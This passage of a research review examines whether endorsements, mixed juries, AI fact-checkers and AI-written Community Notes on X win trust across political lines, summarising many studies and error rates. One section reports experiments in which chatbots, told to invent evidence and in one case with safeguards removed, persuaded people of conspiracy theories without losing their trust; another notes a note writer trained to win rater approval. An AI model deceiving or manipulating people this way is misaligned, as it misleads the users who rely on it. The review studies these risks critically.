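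Endorsements can also reduce support for what they endorse. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, asked 14,946 Americans in October 2020 whether they would take a free COVID-19 vaccine, and varied who had endorsed it. President Trump's endorsement cut the share who said they probably would by 9.2 percentage points. Democrats became less willing and strong Republicans somewhat more willing. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

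Trump was running for re-election and had an obvious interest in a quick vaccine, so Democrats had reason to ignore his endorsement. Instead, it made them less willing to be vaccinated. They seem to have taken it as a bad sign, perhaps that officials had rushed the approval. When Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the experiment in spring 2021 with 7,249 unvaccinated people, endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama each lowered willingness by about ten points, even though many of the participants were Democrats.

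By then, vaccine hesitancy was most common among Republicans, so Trump's support for the vaccine was more surprising. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) studied 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to say yes rather than no to getting it.

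Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, tested a similar message outside a survey. They spent almost $100,000 on a YouTube advert that showed Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News, and ran it in 1,014 randomly chosen counties where vaccination lagged. They estimate that it produced 103 extra vaccinations per county. If the advert had no effect, an increase that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. The effect was smaller in the counties that supported Trump most, perhaps because people who were still unvaccinated there were more determined not to get the vaccine.

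### Fact-checkers with a declared side

Politicians differ in many ways besides party, such as fame and expertise. Lee and colleagues removed these differences by inventing a "Blue Fact-Checker" and a "Red Fact-Checker" that issued identical corrections. In April 2024, they showed 216 liberals and conservatives six true and six fake headlines. Participants in the Blue group first read that their checker leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false. The Red group read the reverse, and a third group saw no fact-checks. The table gives the average accuracy rating of the fake headlines, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

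| Fake headline | No fact-check | Checker on the reader's side | Checker on the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the reader's side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Hurts the reader's side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

The last column of the top row shows the voter's situation. When a checker known to oppose participants' side rejected a story they liked, they believed the checker almost as much as they believed one on their own side. This result fits poorly with the theory of suspected slant, which predicts a large gap. Participants may have thought the checker was selective but not dishonest, because they were told which politicians it criticised but not that its judgments were wrong.

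Lee and colleagues highlight conservatives who read fake stories that favoured liberals. These participants rated the stories 2.45 without a fact-check and 1.73, the lowest rating in the study, when the liberal checker rejected them. The researchers suggest that a checker seems more objective when it rules against its own side. However, the other averages they report imply a rating of about 2.0 when the conservative checker rejected the same stories. Each of these groups had 30 to 38 people, so a gap of 0.3 points between the two checkers could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment by Swire and others on false statements by Trump, in which it made little difference whether the correction came from Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan website.

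Ruling against one's own side therefore seems to help only a little, if at all, when a fact-check already gives its reasons. Berinsky's result supports this, because the Republican senator in his experiment spoke after two organisations had refuted the rumour. An endorsement might matter more for a verdict given without reasons, but neither experiment tested that.

### Juries, expert panels and algorithms

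A platform could ask a mixed group to decide instead of relying on a single endorser. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans in summer 2023 about who should judge whether online posts are harmfully misleading. Each person rated 20 imaginary juries on questions such as whether they were trustworthy and fair. The researchers told everyone to suppose they disagreed with the jury's decision, because people accept almost any judge who agrees with them.

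| Who decides | Average legitimacy, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 30 nationally representative laypeople who passed a knowledge test and discuss the post | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| 30 politically balanced laypeople who passed the test and discuss the post | 4.15 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Three politically balanced laypeople | 3.61 |
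| Three nationally representative laypeople | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Republicans and Democrats both preferred experts to a small group of untested laypeople. But Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, and preferred the best kind of lay jury to the best kind of expert panel. Democrats preferred the expert panel, and independents rated the two about equally. A knowledge test made lay juries more acceptable to both parties, which suggests that Republicans object more to the people who usually have expertise than to expertise itself.

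A politically balanced jury of three scored 0.17 points above a nationally representative one, but this advantage disappeared once juries had 30 tested members who could talk to each other. This may be because readers assume that 30 people drawn from the whole country will include both parties anyway. Increasing the jury from 30 to 3,000 members did not raise its score.

The algorithm scored barely higher than the coin flip. Few participants would have had a modern chatbot in mind, and the question gave them no reason to think the algorithm was accurate, but the result shows how little legitimacy people grant an unexplained algorithm. Martel and colleagues suggest that experts or lay juries could set the standards for training and testing algorithms, which might give the algorithms some of those groups' legitimacy, but they did not test this.

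Pan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment for *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). They showed 93 American Facebook users four real posts each and told them that an expert panel, an algorithm, a jury of users or a paid contractor had removed each post or left it up. The researchers had actually chosen the decisions at random. On a legitimacy scale with a range of 20 points, the expert panel scored 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 above the jury. Whether people agreed with the decision made a difference of up to 7.4 points.

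Expert panels had about the same advantage whether or not people agreed with the decision, so there is no sign that a respected panel makes an unwelcome decision much easier to accept. Pan and colleagues also asked which of the four was most impartial, and 51% chose the algorithm. But only 30% chose it as the most trustworthy, and 34% chose it as the least. Many said it lacked human understanding or performed poorly. People can consider a machine unbiased, as the machine heuristic predicts, and still not want it to make the decision.

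Neither study measured whether anyone believed a verdict. People accept many decisions as legitimate without thinking they are correct. For example, a defendant's family may respect the court but still think he is innocent.

### Opponents who write together

A mixed group might also produce better verdicts, regardless of how readers see it. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), 432 people wrote notes that added context to misleading political posts. Each person wrote a note alone, then agreed on a joint version with a partner in an online chat. Some pairs shared a party and others did not, and partners in half of the pairs learned each other's party. Experts then rated how helpful the notes were, from 0 to 10.

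Joint notes scored 3.4 on average, compared with 2.9 for individual ones, though some of this gain may have come from having a second attempt. Working together raised the score by 0.76 points when partners did not know each other's party, but by only 0.16 when they did. Separate groups of Democratic and Republican raters saw no improvement in the notes from pairs who knew. Knowing a partner's party also reduced the gain in same-party pairs, so hostility between opponents can't be the whole explanation.

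Mixed pairs had an advantage only on posts by Republicans, where they gained 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. On posts by Democrats, the pair's composition made no clear difference.

Readers can be impressed by a group's political mix only if they know its members' politics, but the members seem to work better when they do not know one another's. A platform that wants opponents to vouch for a verdict could hide the members' parties while they write and reveal the mix to readers afterwards. The experiment did not test whether readers would then find the notes more convincing.

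### Institutions that vouch for facts

Readers do not always see institutions that call themselves non-partisan as non-partisan. Berinsky used the American Medical Association and AARP as non-partisan sources in his news stories. He cites a 2009 survey about who could be trusted to recommend the right thing on health care, in which 68% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the American Medical Association. For AARP, the figures were 69% and 43%.

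Some official bodies persuade both parties. In June 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues asked 30,857 people about mask rules and told half of them which option the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended. The recommendation raised support for that option by six percentage points, from about 24%, and the effect was the same across parties. *Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization* reports that a single 30-second message from election officials raised trust in elections by about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Those officials were vouching for their own work, so people did not always need an outside endorser.

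The closest human test of a mixed endorsement is the October 2020 vaccine experiment, in which some participants read that both Trump and Fauci had endorsed the vaccine. The joint endorsement cancelled out the harm of Trump's endorsement alone and eliminated the split between the parties. But it was not clearly better than no endorsement, and it did worse than Fauci's endorsement alone. Adding an endorser whom half the audience distrusts can therefore remove the benefit of an endorser whom most people accept.

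None of these experiments, and none of the studies of AI labels, explanations and citations, had institutions of differing politics vouch for an AI system or its verdicts. The effect of such an endorsement therefore has to be inferred from results on human sources. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, notes that much less is known about the public's views of AI fact-checking than about its views of human fact-checkers and juries.

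Those results apply best when an opponent endorses a single verdict. If a conservative policy institute confirmed that a damaging story about a Democratic governor was false, it would be in much the same position as the Republican who denied the death panel rumor. It could read the state's accounts for itself, and readers of either party could see that it had nothing to gain by clearing the governor.

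Endorsing a whole system differs from endorsing a single claim because the institution would be vouching for thousands of answers it had never seen. It would need to test the system, and readers would need to believe that it knew how. The endorsement would also lack the surprise of a statement against interest, since nobody could tell in advance which party the answers would hurt. But an institution that endorses a system before seeing its answers takes a risk, and its supporters may find it harder to complain when an answer goes against them.

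### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans who distrust AI and ask them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a series of political headlines are to be true. Participants would then read an AI's verdicts and rate the headlines again. Before the verdicts, a short notice would say who had tested the AI and found it accurate. A computer would randomly choose one of these versions for each person:

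- no institution
- one conservative institution or one liberal one
- two conservative institutions or two liberal ones
- one conservative and one liberal institution.

Comparing a notice that names two institutions from the same side with a notice that names only one would show the effect of adding a second institution. Comparing the mixed pair with the two one-sided pairs would isolate the effect of diversity, because all three notices name two institutions. The institutions would have to be about equally well known and equally trusted by their own side. They would also have to have tested the system, or the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the notice was fictional.

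The analysis has to average over both parties because a one-sided pair may be the most persuasive to people who share its politics. In the earlier example of two independent checkers, the voter ended at an average of 69% with the two one-sided pairs and at 80% with one checker from each side. A mixed pair can therefore be the best choice for a divided public even if it isn't the best for any one reader.

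The main outcome should be the change in belief about each headline, not a rating of the AI. Some of the verdicts should be wrong, to show whether an endorsement helps people tell true headlines from false ones or only increases the AI's influence. If belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each person rates one headline, researchers would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. They would need fewer people if each person rated several headlines.

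### What endorsement could cost

An institution might lose its own followers by vouching for an AI that sometimes rules against them. Clayton and Willer found that Republicans thought no less of their party after reading statements by Republicans who accepted the 2020 result, but they say the effect on individual candidates is less clear. A policy institute that endorses an AI is more like a candidate than a party, since its supporters can easily move to a rival. If they do, the endorsement will also stop reassuring the people it was meant for.

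Mixed bodies may also agree only on easy cases. Lee and colleagues used only fake headlines that both a left-leaning fact-checker and a right-leaning or centrist one had already debunked, so their results may not extend to claims on which such checkers disagree. Juncosa and colleagues report that only 13.55% of X posts with a proposed Community Note ever have one displayed. Many of the rejected notes were probably poor, but the figure suggests that requiring agreement between opponents can leave many posts without a note.

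Testing an AI against an answer key that both sides accept has the same weakness. The key would leave out the disputed claims that a distrustful reader most wants help with, so a system could score well and still be slanted on them. The institutions could at least publish how many claims they dropped because they could not agree. They would also need to test the system independently of one another.

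A seal of approval can also remain in place after the system has become less accurate. An AI company can replace its model within months and change its instructions in a day, so a seal awarded in January could appear beside the answers of a quite different system in June. The institutions could limit the seal to a named version, set an expiry date and repeat their tests without warning. But people who rarely open a link are unlikely to check the date on a seal, so the company would have to remove the seal automatically whenever the system changed.

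## Experiments in which the AI is wrong

If the governor did spend the flood money on his house, the voter would be better off ignoring a chatbot that called the headline false. A source from her own side, or an endorsement by a mixed pair of institutions, would make her more likely to believe the wrong verdict. Credibility is worth having only if people believe an AI more when it is right than when it is wrong, and experiments can test this only if some of the AI's answers are wrong.

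### An early ChatGPT that rarely confirmed true headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, could click a button to see them, or saw fact-checks by humans. Part of the sample said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

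ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web access and is now outdated, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses part of the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52%.

ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines, but its checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment was an estimated 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw the checks than among people who saw none (95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 higher). Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, 15.6 of which came from greater belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so its checks could hardly have raised belief in them as much.

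ChatGPT called four true headlines false, which lowered belief in them by 12.8 points. Among people who had a button to open ChatGPT's checks, those who opened one were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly rejected. But they chose which checks to open, and may have opened them mostly for headlines they were already inclined to believe.

### How often newer chatbots are wrong

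Later chatbots stopped declining to answer, and were both right and wrong more often. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots refused 31% of its questions about false claims in August 2024 and none a year later. The share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and the remaining share, which rejected it, rose from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to companies letting their chatbots answer more prompts and search the web.

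Two tests published in August 2026 give different impressions of more recent systems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard that asked the six chatbots most used in the United States about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, one question was neutral and another assumed that the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and left them completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

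From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put questions to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their own fact-checks of the same claims. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model all said that an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window was real. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves.

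The results probably differ mainly because the tests covered different material at different times. Some of the stories in NPR's test had been circulating for months, and NewsGuard had already investigated all of them. Most of the errors Full Fact found concerned pictures and videos, often from breaking news, and occurred before Full Fact had published its own article. Once the article was out, the chatbots often corrected themselves and cited it, though some kept repeating the error.

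Chatbots may therefore be least reliable when nobody else has checked a claim. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, giving models summaries of relevant articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Reliability also varies with language. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that six commercial chatbots did worse on news in Hindi and relied heavily on English-language sources.

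NPR's test also can't show whether chatbots have become better at confirming true claims, because all its stories were false. A chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The bots that He and colleagues built from GPT-5.1 correctly judged 80% to 91% of true headlines, compared with 15% for ChatGPT 3.5, but they were instructed to consult human fact-checkers.

Some checkers err in the other direction, by approving misleading claims. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of how people check articles based on data, an automatic checker agreed with the researchers on 44 of 45 verdicts about accurate claims but only 12 of 29 about misleading ones. In most of the other 17, it approved the claim. A single accuracy figure would hide this weakness, which matters a great deal to someone who wants help spotting misleading claims.

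### How accurate a checker has to be

The partisan bots in the experiments by He and colleagues made some mistakes, so the results also show how people responded to wrong verdicts, both when they had to use each bot in turn (Study 1) and when they chose one (Study 2).

The average changes in trust, on a five-point scale, give a rough break-even point. If a checker is right about a share *p* of headlines, correct verdicts help *p* of the time and wrong ones hurt the rest of the time. The two cancel out when

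*p* × (effect of a correct verdict) = (1 − *p*) × (effect of a wrong verdict).

For true headlines in Study 1, *p* is 0.96/(0.93 + 0.96), or about 51%. The calculation leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts.

| Headlines | Change in trust after a correct verdict | Change in trust after a wrong verdict | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, Study 1 | +0.93 | −0.96 | 51% |
| False, Study 1 | −0.78 | +0.45 | 37% |
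| True, Study 2 | +1.09 | −1.02 | 48% |
| False, Study 2 | −0.85 | +0.27 | 24% |

On true headlines, wrong verdicts shifted people's beliefs about as much as correct ones. People were harder to mislead about false headlines, perhaps because some of those looked implausible anyway. For both kinds, the bots' accuracy was far above break-even, the point where the gains from correct verdicts equal the losses from wrong ones. With 85% accuracy on true headlines, the average gain in Study 1 would have been 0.65 points. ChatGPT 3.5 would have fallen below break-even on true headlines, since only three of its seven clear verdicts on them were right.

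The break-even figures are approximate, because He and colleagues did not choose at random which verdicts would be wrong. The bots probably erred on harder headlines, and people may respond differently to those headlines even when the verdict is correct.

A checker can also be far above break-even on average and still do harm on a particular subject. Suppose it judges 80 true headlines on routine subjects with 95% accuracy, and 20 true headlines about a breaking scandal with 40% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but it would lower trust in the scandal headlines by an average of 0.2 points. If most of those headlines damaged one party, that party's opponents could reasonably complain about a problem that isn't visible in the overall score.

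A chatbot's mistakes also don't cancel out across readers. He and colleagues found that their bots gave highly consistent verdicts when different people asked about the same headline. If a thousand people ask the same chatbot, nearly all of them may get the same wrong answer, whereas if each asked a different friend, some would get the right one. The average also gives every headline equal weight, though a mistake about a medicine can do far more harm than one about a politician's house.

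### When an AI argues for a conspiracy theory

He and colleagues' bots were meant to be accurate, but *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI is used to mislead. The study recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued either for the theory or against it, as in the earlier debunking dialogues. In most versions, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

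| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-4o's arguments for a conspiracy theory persuaded people about as well as its arguments against it, unless the researchers told the model to be accurate. Removing OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model would already promote the theories. The three newer models in the table were also persuasive in both directions. So people who change their minds after hearing evidence from a chatbot, as they did in the debunking experiments, have not necessarily been able to tell whether the evidence is sound.

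Participants in the first study did not lose trust in the AI when it misled them. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation that promoted a theory, and by 0.37 after one that debunked it. They also rated the misleading arguments as stronger and more informative. The gap in trust is small, and trust was slightly higher after debunking in an analysis that pools all four studies, so it is not clear that deception increases trust more than honesty does. Participants learned that the AI had misled them only when the researchers told them.

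People who trusted AI less changed their beliefs less when the chatbot promoted a theory, but also when it debunked one. General distrust of AI therefore gave them some protection, but a way to resist only the wrong answers would help voters more.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the effect of its arguments for the theories by roughly two-thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them. But it could still mislead people with true statements, so checking each of its claims would not be enough. For example, a chatbot could truthfully tell the voter that builders arrived at the governor's house a week after the flood money reached the state, and leave out that the governor had paid them himself.

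Other results are more encouraging. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. In the first study, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. Debunking also produced more large changes of mind and had much more influence on what people said they would post on social media. However, the correction came immediately and included an admission that the AI had probably lied, and people misled by a chatbot at home may never get either.

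### Two AIs on opposite sides

If people can't detect a misleading argument, another AI might point out what is wrong with it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. These judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right in about half of those sessions.

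| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Among judges sceptical about COVID-19, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that debate works better than a single adviser for sceptics, who are the hardest to reach. Scepticism about COVID-19 is also different from distrust of AI.

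The sceptics may have gained less from debate because a wrong adviser misled them less often. When a judge's first answer was right and the adviser argued against it, sceptics ended with the right answer in 60.9% of sessions, compared with 39.5% for judges with mainstream views. Yet when the adviser was right and the judge started out wrong, sceptics switched almost as often as the others (72.1% against 77.5%). Each figure comes from 40 to 76 sessions, so the finding needs replicating.

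Debate was also compared with a weak alternative, an adviser that was right only half the time. Rahman and colleagues' combined results show that judges finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would be about as accurate with one that was right 70% of the time as they were with debate. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would reach about 79% accuracy. Debate is therefore most useful where a single AI is unreliable or its reliability is unknown. On claims that a good chatbot nearly always gets right, giving the wrong side an equal hearing could make people less accurate.

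Debate did improve judges' sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser.

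### Stated uncertainty

A single AI could give a similar warning by saying when it is unsure. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which stating a model's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice and made them less likely to follow wrong answers. Some kinds of explanation made people more likely to follow wrong answers. But the stated uncertainty has to be accurate. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which chatbots remained too confident even when wrong, though when a chatbot did say it had low confidence, that was a good sign that its answer was unreliable. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, the automatic checker gave an "unverifiable" verdict only once in 79 attempts, and never on the one claim the researchers considered unverifiable.

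Readers also have to work out what "unsure" means, and the experiments give conflicting evidence about how they do it. DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them. Participants may have taken phrases such as "It is possible that" as partial support. They probably had not noticed that ChatGPT was unsure about 13 true headlines and only two false ones. That pattern would have justified raising a 50% belief in such a headline to 87%, but belief in the 13 true headlines did not clearly rise.

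In Study 1 by He and colleagues, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 points and in true ones by 0.63. In Study 2, the same verdict lowered trust in false headlines by 0.66 but raised trust in true ones by 0.19. The bots could search the web, so people may have thought that a true story would have turned up. A statement of uncertainty is more useful if readers can tell from it whether a failed search counts against the claim. For instance, the AI could say that no outlet has yet reported on the claim and that this is normal for an event an hour old.

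The warning also has to be easy to find. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The answer attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never reported it. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count this as a successful debunk.

### Accuracy records

With a public record of a chatbot's past mistakes, people could judge how much to trust it before reading its answer. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is an early attempt at such a record. Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for accuracy, openness about sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions.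 But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

None of the experiments on wrong verdicts gave participants a record of this kind, so its effect on belief is unknown. Without one, people may judge a checker by the few mistakes they notice. One participant in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* stopped using the automatic checker for the rest of the session after it gave a wrong verdict. That may have been too harsh, because the checker was nearly always right about accurate claims. A record showing its results for accurate and misleading claims separately would have been a better guide to when to use it.

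To address the voter's suspicion of a slant, the record would also have to list mistakes separately for claims that hurt each party, which requires many more questions. A chatbot that answered 22 different questions correctly could still be wrong about one question in eight, because a chatbot with that error rate would get all 22 right about 5% of the time. Asking the same questions every day shows whether the answers change but adds little evidence about how the chatbot would do on a new headline.

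## Field evidence from AI-written Community Notes

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to read an AI's verdicts. On X, volunteers have rated tens of thousands of AI-written fact-checks through Community Notes, which shows a note only when people who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes these ratings, and they are the best available evidence on whether both political sides accept AI fact-checks in ordinary use.

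### How a note reaches readers

Suppose someone posts the headline about the governor's house on X. A contributor can propose a short note, for example that the money went to a county road, with a link to the state's accounts. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses the ratings to decide whether X shows the note under the post, rejects it or leaves it undecided. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it and about five before X will reject it.

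Since September 2025, anyone has been able to apply to run an AI note writer from an X account with a verified email address and phone number. X sends these writers posts that users have flagged, for instance by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true. A new AI writer must first pass a test on 50 notes. Nearly all the links must work, almost none of the notes may be abusive, and a model trained on past ratings must predict that people would find enough of the notes helpful.

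X then limits each AI writer's output according to a score: the number of its notes shown minus the number rejected, divided by the total. A writer that scores 10% may post 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may post 500. Purple text marks the note as AI-written for raters. According to Miller and colleagues, this text appears on the rating form and the note's details page, so someone who reads only the note under a post may not learn that an AI wrote it.

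SpaceXAI runs its own AI note writer, based on Grok. It predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note, drafts several notes, and discards those that raters would probably dislike. After posting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if the early ratings are poor. The company trained one of the writer's two Grok models on what raters had found helpful, so that model has learned to win raters' approval, which doesn't guarantee accuracy.

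### The bridging algorithm

A simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide which notes appear. X's bridging algorithm instead tries to separate how good a note is from how well it suits each rater's politics. It assumes that

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once. It infers raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without data on their party affiliation, and in practice these viewpoints correspond closely to left and right.

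Suppose 80 of the governor's supporters and 20 of his opponents rate two notes on the headline. The first calls the story a smear. The supporters all find it helpful, while the opponents give it an average of 0.2. The second quotes the state's accounts, and both groups give it an average of 0.7. Let the overall mean be 0.5, everyone's leniency 0, and the viewpoints +1 for supporters and −1 for opponents. For the first note, the formula requires

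0.5 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 1.0 and 0.5 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0.2,

which gives a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.4.

| Note | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Average of all 100 ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a smear" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Quotes the accounts | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2 |

The first note has a higher average rating, but the second has a higher helpfulness score, which is the score X uses. In the algorithm's model, the first note's politics account for most of its popularity.

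The method has known weaknesses. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that, after adjusting for viewpoint, the algorithm gives careless or strategic raters as much influence over a note's score as careful ones, which also slows agreement. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the algorithm on simulated ratings and found that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes.

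### Notes compared with plain flags

Unlike a "false" label, a community note gives a reason. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs studied how this affects trust. According to Miller and colleagues, the study found that people trusted fact-checks more when the text addressed the specific post than when they saw a generic misinformation flag. Bobek and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people trust community notes more than professional fact-checks.

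These summaries suggest different reasons why people trust notes. If the reason is the explanation, professional fact-checkers could earn the same trust by adding one. But an AI writer might lose that advantage if people trust notes because ordinary users wrote them. The first reason fits the experiments on conspiracy theories better, since most of the persuasion there came from evidence. The study appeared before X admitted AI writers, so it doesn't measure how people react to an AI's notes.

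### One AI writer against human writers

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast searched for evidence, with instructions to include sources from the left, centre and right. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then decided whether to write a note. It rejected about 36% of posts, most of which it classed as not needing one. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

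The table groups raters by the viewpoint X's algorithm had inferred for them. The last column gives the AI's advantage on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 100 (helpful), estimated with a statistical model that allows for differences between individual notes and raters.

| Raters | AI notes: average share of helpful ratings | Human notes: average share of helpful ratings | AI advantage in the model |
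|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 9.5 |
| Centrist | 89.6% | 76.8% | 9.8 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 1.2 |

In the statistical model, AI notes scored 9.8 points higher than human notes among centrists, but only 1.2 points higher among right-leaning raters (9.8 − 8.6). The raw percentages for right-leaning raters favour the AI notes by nearly six points, but they don't adjust for some people rating everything more generously, so the model's estimate is probably more reliable. On either measure, right-leaning raters liked the AI notes at least as much as the human ones.

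Li and Bakker's main model treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, with negative numbers on the left. If *v* is a rater's viewpoint, the AI's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 is

0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*².

The preference for AI notes over human notes falls to zero at about 0.55 on the right, but only at about −1.0 on the left. Raters further out should prefer human notes. The exact crossing points depend on the shape of the curve the researchers chose, but they suggest that AI notes appeal least to the people whose agreement is hardest to get.

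The AI's sources may have put some right-leaning raters off. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% for humans, who cited posts on X far more often. Li and Bakker didn't test whether these sources reduced the AI's support on the right. Raters overall were more likely to praise the AI's sources than the humans' sources, and critics of the AI's notes were less likely than critics of human notes to call them argumentative or biased.

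Critics of the AI notes were more likely than critics of human notes to say that the post had not needed a note (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI often took jokes or opinions literally. Its advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and close to zero on AI-generated images and videos.

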